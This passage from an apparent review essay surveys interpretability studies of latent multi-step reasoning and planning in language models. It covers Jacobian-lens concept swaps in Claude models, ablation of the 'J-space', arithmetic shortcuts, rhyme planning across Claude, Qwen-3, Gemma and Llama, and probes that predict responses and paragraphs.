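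A third technique, the tuned lens, trains a translator for each layer to predict the model's eventual output. It does this so well that it tends to skip the intermediate steps, which makes it a poor choice for finding out how the model reached that output. On a question that leads through Mars to the answer "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards (38% of the way up, since they number layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's size), whereas the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

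A readout is still only a kind of probe. To find out whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another. Each token has its own J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. For a source concept *s*, such as "spider", and a target *t*, such as "ant", they put the two vectors side by side in a matrix *V* and compute

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

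The first formula calculates how much of each vector the activation *h* contains, allowing for any overlap between them. In the second, σ swaps the two amounts. If an activation contained 5 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the edited activation would contain 0.5 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same. They make this swap at every token position and let the model continue.

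### From spider to ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes its top answer to "6".

The intermediate concept doesn't have to be in the language of the text. When Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" before the model gave the Chinese for "big". When they replaced the vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese for "long". So the edited representation wasn't specific to the Chinese word the model was about to write.

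Exchanging the "spider" and "ant" vectors could have changed the answer directly, if the "spider" vector contained a little of "8" and the "ant" vector a little of "6". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared exchanges of the intermediate concept with exchanges of the answer, over different ranges of layers. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier at the median. If it had worked only by changing the answer directly, both kinds of exchange should have taken effect at the same depth.

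They then tested 50 factual questions with one unwritten step, replacing the true intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are much more informative than a single published success, but they may not apply to ordinary prose, because the researchers wrote the questions to need one definite intermediate concept. A failed replacement doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut, since its representation of the concept may not line up with the vector for one word.

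The Dallas and spider examples both depend on facts that the model learned in training, but arguments often require conclusions from premises that the reader has only just met. Another test comes closer to this. The prompt gave a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and answer with one letter. Although the prompt named both strategies, the lens strongly showed only the one that fit the outcome. Exchanging the two strategies made the "happy" model choose B and the "sad" one choose A. The inference is very easy, but the model couldn't have recalled the answer from training, because it depended on the outcome stated in the prompt.

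### Two unwritten steps in a sum

Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens shows none of 21, 42 and 49. They then rise in the ranking together until about layer 71, where they separate in the order the calculation requires. The number 21 reaches the top first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

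Gurnee and colleagues checked this order with patching. They averaged the activations over many prompts in which the bracket came to 21, did the same for prompts in which it came to some other number, and added the difference between the two averages to the residual stream at a single layer. Patching changed the answer at around layer 71 but not at earlier or later layers. The same kind of patch worked for 42 at around layer 79 and for 49 only in the last few layers. The model therefore used each number at about the depth where it had appeared in the lens.

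They also made an attribution graph of the same calculation in Sonnet 4.5, using J-lens vectors instead of transcoder features. The node for 42 received input from the node for 21 and from one for "doubled", a word that isn't in the prompt. The model had apparently merged "times" and "2" into one operation before applying it. When the researchers replaced "doubled" with "tripled", the answer became 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

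In two further tests, they inserted the number 63 at different stages of the calculation. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. In both cases, later layers did to 63 what they would have done to the number it replaced. If the swap had merely pushed 63 towards the output, the model would have become more likely to answer "63" both times. This is about as close as current experiments come to showing that a model derives an intermediate conclusion from what it has read and then uses it to derive something else.

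For the addition inside the bracket, however, 21 appeared in the graph already computed, with no input from the 4, and replacing 4 or 17 with other numbers had almost no effect on the answer. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model computes this first sum using representations that the lens doesn't detect.

### A small part of the activation

Most of what a model represents doesn't show up in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that one can build by adding together a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The nearest such sum to a real activation is its J-space component, which never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes a small selection of the brain's information available for many purposes at once. Their comparison concerns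 the work that the J-space does, and they take no position on whether a model has experiences. (After chat training, the J-space also takes on the point of view of the Assistant, the character that answers the user.)

To address the possible objection that the exchanges succeed only because the lens determines where the researchers look, they made a second representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. Only about 10 to 15% of the variance of the resulting direction lay in the J-space.

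They then swapped concepts along different parts of this direction on 90 two-step questions. Swapping only the J-space part produced the expected new answer on 61% of trials, about the same as the 60% from swapping the J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainder, which holds most of the variance, produced it on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space part at its original value throughout the network, the rate fell to 6%. So when swapping the remainder changed an answer, it was usually because later layers read the remainder and wrote the new concept into the J-space. A probe trained on the full activations could easily detect China from the large part that contributes little to the answer.

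The economy argument for the construction view predicts that the model can use a single representation for more than one kind of inference. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in sentences about the capital, the language and the continent, and the model answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. This result fits the prediction and would be hard to explain if the model used a separate association for each question.

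The result was much less clean over the full set of trials. Gurnee and colleagues tried countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each and twelve exchanges per question. The fitting answer came first on 76 of the 192 trials, or 40%, and on 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. At ordinary strength, the exchange succeeded on 42 of the 48 country trials and none of the number-word trials. Failures were most common where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. *J-Space* takes the totals as meaningful evidence that the model reuses concepts, but not that the concept perfectly controls the answer. The difference between categories matters more for the construction view. It fits the piecemeal version, in which the model has a widely usable representation for countries and may treat small numbers in some other way. Or the model may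 have a reusable representation of "three" that the vector for the word "three" doesn't capture.

### Fluent text without the J-space

A model can use the same fact through the J-space in one task and without it in another. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage that never named the language. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space during the question that followed. When asked to name the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The results were much the same with eight passages.

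In some tasks the information doesn't enter the J-space at all. Models that continue a text with short lines keep track of the number of characters so they can break each line at about the right place. While Sonnet 4.5 was doing this, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they then asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, though the model never wrote one, and the swap changed its answer from F to S.

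A model might maintain the tone, grammar and layout of a written argument through processes like those that continued the Spanish text, and need the J-space only when it must draw a conclusion from what it has represented. None of these experiments tested this on an argument, but the language experiment does show that fluent, suitable prose is poor evidence that the model is using any particular conclusion.

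Gurnee and colleagues also removed the J-space's contents in bulk. At each token position, over a band of middle layers, they found the ten J-lens vectors most strongly present and deleted the activation's component along each. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, because deleting those would have directly interfered with its output. When they used the widest band of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, most of the model's next-token predictions changed much less. The predictions that did change often depended on something the passage implied but didn't state, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a plant's name. In these cases, the model produced a plausible but more generic continuation.

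They tried the same ablation on fourteen tasks. Even at full strength, it had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging whether a review was positive, or copying an answer out of a given passage. It badly hurt performance on analogies, simple ciphers, summaries and some other tasks, leaving Sonnet 4.5 well below an unablated Haiku 4.5. Performance on math word problems fell much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its working, presumably because a written step doesn't have to stay in the J-space.

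Besides reasoning tasks, the ablation also impaired translation, sonnet writing and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, many of which look more like recall than inference. Yet the paper gives one-step factual recall as an example of processing that doesn't require the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model needs the J-space when it must pass an intermediate result to a later process that depends on the context, but they say they can't predict which tasks require this. Until someone can, a drop in performance under ablation doesn't by itself show that a task involves an intermediate conclusion.

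### Shortcuts and rules of thumb

Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, as do spiders and the number eight. A model could therefore answer such questions correctly without any intermediate step, even if the exchanges show that Anthropic's models do take one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out. For example, if a model is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, the intermediate step is the year 1984. But the model might answer "the United States" just because the actress and the country often appear in the same text. Yang and colleagues kept only questions whose starting point and answer were unlikely to have appeared together in training, and removed those that a model could answer by guessing.

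They then counted how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing out the intermediate step. The best models of the time did this for about 80% of the questions when the step was a country, but for 5% when it was a year. The models did far better when they could write the step out.

These figures closely match the exchange experiments, in which exchanging countries nearly always worked and exchanging number words never did. The comparison is imperfect, since Yang and colleagues counted correct answers while Gurnee and colleagues counted answers that followed an edit, and a year isn't the same as a small number. Still, both results are hard to reconcile with a single mechanism that treats every kind of intermediate conclusion alike.

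In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on multi-step arithmetic problems, where each step defines one variable in terms of another. When the premises always came in a fixed pattern, the network learned to work through the steps internally and did well on new problems, but when their order varied, what it learned did not generalise.

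The trouble came largely from problems that subtract a variable. If *a* = 5 + 2 and *b* = *a* − 3, a network can get the right answer by stringing the numbers together with their signs, 5 + 2 − 3, without working out *a*. This fails for *b* = 10 − *a*, because the 5 and the 2 both change sign. A network that has learned this method will seem to handle intermediate conclusions until it is given such a problem. Lin and colleagues report the same weakness in much larger models. Recombining numbers in this way can pass many tests, and it is what one would expect if the reproduction view were right.

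The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in smaller models also implement rules of thumb. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to examine features of this general type from the earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One is active when a sum ends in 95. According to the lens, it responds to numbers that end in 5 and to numbers whose last two digits are near 95. It combines these two vague results into a more precise one by promoting numbers that fit both, which end in 95 or thereabouts, and suppressing their neighbours. Another feature works like an entry in a lookup table. It responds when both numbers being added fall within certain ranges, and outputs an approximate total.

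Such rules are compatible with the ordered steps in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The model may use a collection of crude features to get from 4 and 17 to 21, which would explain why exchanging the 4 or the 17 had no effect. Nobody has traced that addition in detail, however. Later layers then double the 21. On this account, the bag of heuristics produces the intermediate conclusion, and the construction view describes what happens to it next. The two views would still make different predictions about problems that no learned rule fits.

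### What the lens misses

The J-lens has one vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, but many concepts take more than one token to write. On a question whose unwritten step was photosynthesis, the lens could show only the fragment "phot". For such cases, Gurnee and colleagues made a second lens, the "template lens". For each word they chose, they averaged the model's activations at the end of passages that stop just before that word, then compared the result with the averages for other words. When they used this lens to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in the model's activations on a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". On questions with longer intermediate words, the J-lens's success rate fell sharply but the template lens's did not. However, researchers have to choose the template lens's vocabulary in advance,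 and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

Another drawback of the averaging is that it replaces the rest of the network with a single linear map, whereas the real layers respond differently to different inputs. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, who can't tell whether these are noise or something they have failed to recognise. They also don't know whether the blank readouts in the first third of the network mean that the model has no such concepts there or only that the lens can't detect them. In the J-lens version of the attribution graph, most of the influence on the answer passes through unnamed nodes.

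Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work. According to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments on an open-weight model. This matters because nobody outside Anthropic can look inside the Claude models. In the same collection, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, accepted that the representations a model can report are also the ones available for flexible reasoning. But they questioned the estimate that the J-space holds about 25 concepts at once, far more than the three or four items usually credited to human working memory. They suspected that many of the 25 were different words for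 the same thing.

Later experiments by Gurnee and colleagues supported this. As Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time, and one or two in any single layer. When the list was of animals, the lens showed nearly the whole group, including animals the model hadn't reached yet. Tasks also competed when the researchers asked the model to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. The fruit and the answer to the calculation hardly ever appeared at the same token, and the answer reached the top five words on 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the calculation was the only extra task.

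This limit could matter for an argument whose premises support the conclusion only when combined. The closed bridge, the flooded road and the time of the tide might count as one scene, as the animals did, or they might compete for space. Unlike a person, a model can use attention to retrieve a premise from anywhere earlier in the text, which helps somewhat. But the number of unwritten steps it can take after that depends on how many layers remain.

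The lens's most serious limitation for studying arguments is that it lists concepts without showing how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which concept the model is applying to which. This hardly matters when a question has only one sensible answer, but an intermediate conclusion in an argument is a claim, and the same few words can belong to quite different claims. If the lens showed "road", "closed" and "late" for the port text, the model might have inferred that the closed road will make the delivery late, or merely that the road closed late.

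## Planning a text before writing it

Someone who opens an argument with "The bridge is closed" usually already plans to conclude that the delivery will be late. A language model might also choose its conclusion first and then pick premises that lead to it, or it might write one plausible premise after another and then conclude whatever they support. Either procedure can produce the port argument. The experiments with spiders and sums don't distinguish between them, because in those experiments the model answers immediately, without writing any intermediate steps.

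Much of the evidence on planning comes from rhyming couplets. The second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first, and the words before it have to lead up to it. Researchers can check the rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary.

### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning has two conditions. Suppose a model has read *n* tokens and holds a representation of a later token or concept *t*. Forward planning means that this representation causes the model to write *t* at position *n* + *k*, where *k* is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes first. Backward planning means that the same representation causes the model to write a context that makes *t* fit.

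Their example of meeting the first condition but not the second is "The capital of Texas is Austin". After reading "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model could predict the word in between, "is", without knowing the capital. It has found its answer early but probably doesn't use it to choose that word.

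A plan requires both forward and backward planning. Any answer that a model works out slightly ahead of time involves forward planning, and a gloomy tone could meet the test for backward planning by leading a model to write about closed bridges and floods before it had settled on any claim about the delivery. In the port argument, a plan would be a representation of the claim that the delivery will be late, active before the model writes the first premise. Replacing that representation should change both the conclusion and the facts the model offers as premises.

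### Rhymes in Claude models

Hanna and Ameisen took their definition from an experiment by the Anthropic researchers who traced the path from Dallas to Austin. Those researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed that at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later made the model more likely to write that word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

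The researchers found candidate rhymes this early in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or it may have planned with representations that the researchers' features didn't capture.

The researchers then edited these features. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break and activating a feature for "green" changed the last word, while the same edit at other tokens had no effect. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" through features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different lead-up that suited "habit". So in this couplet the representation met both conditions.

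The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The published examples vary in how well the line prepares for that word. After a line about moonlight, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the meadow leads naturally to "green". In a poem about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing prepares for the word. The 70% therefore measures forward planning, and the rate of backward planning was presumably lower.

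A Jacobian-lens exchange like the one between "spider" and "ant" gave a similar result in a newer Claude model. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that exchanging "fight" for "light" changed "coming fight" to "morning light". Both words rhyme with "night", so the exchange changed the planned word but not the rhyme scheme. The model wrote "morning", which suits "light" much better than "fight", before it reached the rhyme. However, this is one example, and the model adapted only one word to the new rhyme.

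### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (weights). They began with about the shortest plan their definition allows. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant", so the right article depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet.

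The test used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an". The smallest models always wrote "a". The share of these 105 cases in which a model correctly wrote "an" rose steadily with model size, to more than 80% for the 14-billion-parameter model. In a typical graph from the largest model, features for accounting activated features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activated features that promote "an".

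To test the graphs, Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned word to zero in cases where a model had correctly chosen "an", which made "an" less likely. In cases where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying the same features by five made it more likely, but multiplying randomly chosen features did not. These changes had little effect when the right article was "a", probably because "a" is so common that a model can use it by default.

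There are two ways to explain this without planning. First, the direction that represents "accountant" might happen to overlap with the one that produces "an", so that the first raises the second. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the "accountant" features while holding all other features at their original values. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through other features, including those for choosing an article. Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen cite another task as evidence against this. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should write "is" because the next word is "1", and "is 1" is not a fixed expression.

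The dog sentences also show how a model can have the content but fail to plan backward from it. The small models could do the subtraction, yet they wrote things like "there are 1 dog", where the number had no effect on the verb before it. Larger models made a different mistake when the researchers supplied the wrong verb. After "Now there is", the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters tended to write "1" even when more dogs were left, following the verb instead of the subtraction. A model that has opened an argument with a badly chosen premise might likewise fit its conclusion to that premise, though nobody has shown this with the dog sentences.

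The results were much weaker on a Spanish version of the task, in which the model had to choose between "el" and "la". Even the larger models had few features for the planned noun, and editing those features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have piecemeal planning abilities, each learned for a kind of text where it reduces the training loss enough, rather than one general planning mechanism. This agrees with the piecemeal version of the construction view.

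### Rhymes in Qwen-3

The same models then completed 985 couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, but its graphs mostly showed the improvisation that the Anthropic researchers had expected to find in Haiku, with little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that respond to the last few words of a line of verse became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which supplied the sound to rhyme with. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted these features too early, the models rhymed more than two tokens early and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

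The features for the rhyme sound are active at the end of the first line, so they could still be part of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed them there and boosted the features for a different sound, taken from another couplet. In the larger models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time. These models rhyme only 60% of the time without intervention, so this is a fair success rate, and it shows forward planning.

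The edit also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, and in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters it changed them more than random sampling does. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word off the original second line and the steered one, then had the steered model finish both. If the steered words had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them, but it did so about equally often after either. Without steering, the models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even after the steered words. So these models plan forward to the rhyme, but there is no good evidence that they plan backward from it by choosing earlier words that lead up to it.

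In a few couplets, features for one particular word became active shortly before the model wrote it, which is closer to a plan. Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer the openings of children's stories. Steering with the feature for "night" changed a sentence in which a girl sees a cat and starts to follow it into one in which she sees a cat "in the night". The words "in the" prepare for the noun, but only two words ahead. Even in the largest model, at most about 10% of steered outputs contained the target word, stayed coherent and adapted the earlier words to fit it.

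### What the line break contributes

Haiku's plan was at the line break, whereas Qwen-3 seemed to go back to the rhyming word. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for this difference in three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) with up to 70 billion parameters. They used two methods that need no transcoders, which made it practical to test more than ten models.

The first experiment used linear probes to predict the word the model would eventually rhyme with. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the line break did much better than probes on the words after it, although the rhyme was about eight tokens away. In most of the smaller Qwen and Llama models, the line break had no clear advantage. This suggests that models in all three families start planning at the line break once they are large enough.

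Patching gave a different result. The first lines "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear" differ only in their last word. Ma and Rui copied the residual stream at one position and layer from the model's run on the "fear" line into its run on the "fright" line, then let the model finish the couplet. If the second line now rhymed with "fear", the model was using rhyme information from that position and layer. They tried this at the last word and at the line break, one layer at a time, with five pairs of lines and twenty completions for each pair.

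In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word often changed the rhyme, but patching the line break almost never did. Even when Ma and Rui replaced the line break's activations in every layer at once, the new rhyme appeared in at most 2% of completions. These models go back to "fright" to choose a rhyme. Attention has collected information at the line break that a probe can read, but the models don't use it for that choice.

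Gemma-3-27B was the only exception. In its early layers, the last word mattered as it did in the other models, but around layer 30 of 62, the last word's influence fell sharply and the line break's rose. Patching the line break at layer 33 produced the new rhyme 63% of the time. Replacing the last word's activation with zeros, or with one from a sentence about the weather, had almost no effect, so disturbing the model isn't enough to produce a particular new rhyme.

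Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Three of these attend almost exclusively from the line break to the last word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. But when the researchers let the changed last word influence the line break only through those five heads, the new rhyme appeared in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Random sets of heads had no effect.

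The 0.63 figure comes from only five pairs of lines, and the rate for individual pairs ran from 0.40 to 0.90. Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors, using ten rhyme sounds and a hundred training prompts for each. Gemma-3-27B again differed from the other two large models, with rates of 0.85 to 0.95 at the line break. The difference between the models therefore seems reliable, although its cause is unknown. Size can't fully explain it, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Ma and Rui also cite Maar and colleagues (2026), who used steering and found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters rely on the last word.

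The result for Gemma doesn't meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions either, because Ma and Rui counted how often the rhyme changed but didn't test whether the words before it had adapted. Their prompts also supplied the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", which left the model fewer words to adapt. They add that they can't tell from patching whether the model normally reads this information at the line break or responds to it only when somebody inserts it.

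### Predicting a whole response

Researchers can't trace a rhyme word in an essay, so those who study longer text have mostly asked what they can predict from a model's activations before it starts to write. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small probes on the activations at the end of the prompt. The probes predicted the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps in answers to mathematical problems, and which animal would appear in a story. The probes for chat models were especially good at predicting length and number of steps, and these predictions still correlated with the true values on a different set of problems.

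Another of these tests is closer to argument, because the models had to explain their reasoning before choosing one of several answers. Probes predicted the choice with accuracy well above chance before the explanation began. If the answer was already settled by then, the model could have written the explanation to fit it.

Dong and colleagues call all of this planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that predicting an output from an activation is too weak a test, because a probe can predict the later numbers in 0, 2, 4, 6 even if the model hasn't planned them. For example, hard problems need more reasoning steps than easy ones, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict the number of steps even if the model doesn't represent that number. The success on new problems doesn't rule this out, because difficulty affects the number of steps there too. Similarly, a probe could predict a multiple-choice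 answer by detecting which option the question makes attractive.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave each model the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, one of the models that Dong and colleagues had used, a probe on the last token of the prompt again predicted the animal well. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the activations at that token, in every layer, with those from another prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, the model should now have written about the other animal. Every model they tested did so less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the animal didn't change at all.

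This is strong evidence that the last token of the prompt doesn't determine the animal, but weaker evidence that the model has no animal planned, because the model can still attend to the rest of the original prompt and a plan might be spread over several tokens. Hanna and Ameisen grant that several features may contribute and that the edit worked better on Llama-3 than on the other models. They also point out that the sentences showed no need for a plan. For example, one described "a small, curious fox", but "small, curious" would have suited almost any animal.

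Dong and colleagues also applied their probes at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an outline, then concentrates on local wording, and finally returns to the larger plan. But they trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip may partly occur because the same information takes a different form mid-response. The recovery could come from the text already written, which by then contains more clues to how the response will end.

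### Paragraphs and outlines

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the content of the next paragraph from the residual stream of Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs. In one method, they pasted the activations into a copy of the model with an otherwise blank context and let it write. In the other, they used a linear map to convert the activations into vectors that a separate network could turn into sentences. They compared the results with what the model wrote when given only the first few tokens of the real paragraph.

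The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 on textual similarity. A blank context scored 0.20, a context with the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, and one with the whole preceding text scored 0.82. From such comparisons, Pochinkov and colleagues estimate that the activations hold the equivalent of 5 to 10 tokens of lookahead. This means that the activations are about as informative as the paragraph's opening words, which often name its subject, not that one could read the next ten tokens from them. The second method usually recovered the general subject, but it matched even moderately specific details in only 3% of cases, compared with 15% for the first.

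They also tried to recover an outline of the whole response from the line break after the prompt. Subjects matched at least roughly in 61% of cases, but even minimal details matched in only 24%. The match in subject is weaker evidence of an outline than it seems, because the prompts gave the title and topics of the piece, and activations that only recorded the instructions would contain these too. The low score for details might mean that this small model doesn't outline its responses, or that a linear map can't find the outline.

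Another experiment examined when information about the next paragraph appears in a model's activations. Gemma-2-9B wrote pairs of paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture. Shortly before the paragraph break, text decoded from its activations had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and 0.65 just after it. The model appears to prepare each paragraph when it reaches the start of that paragraph.

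A model that works in this way can still write a well-organised essay if the prompt specifies what should come next, because it can look up the instruction when it reaches the break. Most of the open models in the rhyming experiments similarly looked back at the last word of the first line. Writing an argument this way would be harder if the conclusion weren't in the prompt, because the model would have nothing to look up at the first premise. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open how far the signals they decode affect what the model writes next, since pasting an activation into a blank copy shows what that copy can do with it, but the original model may get its next topic from somewhere else.

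### How far ahead a task makes a model look

How far ahead a model computes may depend on what it is writing. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers on different kinds of text and measured how much the activations over a prompt reveal about later ones. An auxiliary network first compressed each set of activations into one of a limited number of codes. The researchers then calculated the mutual information between the code *A* for the whole prompt and the code *B* for the activation from which the model picks a later token:

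$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This is zero if knowing *A* doesn't help predict *B*. If *B* has two equally likely values and *A* determines which one occurs, it is one bit. The absolute numbers depend on how the compression works, so the researchers compare only values from the same set of measurements.

On sentences from an artificial grammar, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. The result was different when the prompt listed the connections in a network of numbered points, in random order, and the model had to write a route from point 1 to point 2. On short routes with two stops in between, the activations over the prompt held more information about the second stop than about the first. On longer routes, they also remained informative about later stops.

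Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare the task to chaining lemmas into a proof, and the pattern to a person working backwards from the goal. A proof also has a fixed end point, and each step has to connect with the next. But they say the pattern could also arise because the last stop is easier to predict, since it has to connect to point 2 and the prompt lists every connection that point 2 has. The measure shows only that two sets of activations vary together. Nobody replaced the representation of the later stop to see whether the first stop changed.

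The same experiment also tested for plans that the model had considered but not used. Each network contained two correct routes and a decoy, with no shared points between them. On short routes, a model with ordinary next-token training held 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it didn't take as about the decoy. On longer routes, which it solved only 60% of the time, the ratio fell to 1.45. Haiku likewise had "habit" available when it wrote "rabbit". A model could perhaps hold two possible conclusions while it writes the premises, and choose one later.

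### From rhymes to arguments

The Claude experiments show that a transformer can represent a word it hasn't written and choose other words to suit it. This counts against the reproduction view's prediction that models don't plan later text. But most of the open models rhymed without a plan at the line break, so a well-made couplet or argument doesn't show that the model planned it.

A rhyme is also a much smaller target than a conclusion. It is a word or sound about eight tokens away, and the first line has already narrowed the choice. A conclusion is a claim that the model can word in many ways, perhaps two hundred tokens later. The words before a rhyme only have to make it sound natural, whereas premises have to support their conclusion. Ma and Rui found that in ordinary web text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The probes tested only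 for exact tokens, and a model could represent the point of a paragraph without any of its wording. Still, the result suggests that models plan specific words in response to special demands such as rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest why pretraining might produce so little planning. During pretraining, a model that fails to prepare for the conclusion loses little, because the next token it sees comes from the human author, who did prepare. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own words, and a poor opening can lose it the reward. If this hypothesis is right, reasoning models should plan more than models that have only been pretrained. Reasoning models can also write a plan in their chain of thought, which reduces the need to hold one in their activations.

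Ma and Rui suggest applying their patching test next to prose and multi-step reasoning. For the port argument, a researcher could give the model notes about roads, tides and drivers, some pointing to a late delivery and some to a punctual one, and ask for a short argument about whether the noon delivery will be on time, with the conclusion in the last sentence. Before the model wrote its first premise, she would look for a representation of "late" and replace it with one of "on time". If the model had planned forward, the last sentence would change. If it had also planned backward, the premises would change too, from the closed bridge to, say, the driver's early start.

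She could then use the check from the Qwen-3 couplets by cutting off the last sentence and asking an unedited copy of the model to finish the argument. If the copy concluded that the delivery would be on time, the new premises would support the new conclusion. If it still concluded that the delivery would be late, the edit would have changed the conclusion but not the reasons given for it.

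## Premises, conclusions and logical relations inside the model

A model that selects premises to fit a planned conclusion needs a way to distinguish the claims that support it. For example, "The bridge is closed" is a reason to expect a late delivery, but "The bridge is green" isn't, though both describe the same bridge.

Three abilities are easy to confuse: labeling one claim in a finished text as support for another, representing that relation in activations while reading, and using it to determine what to write. A model may have one of these abilities without the others.

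### Labelling relations in a given text

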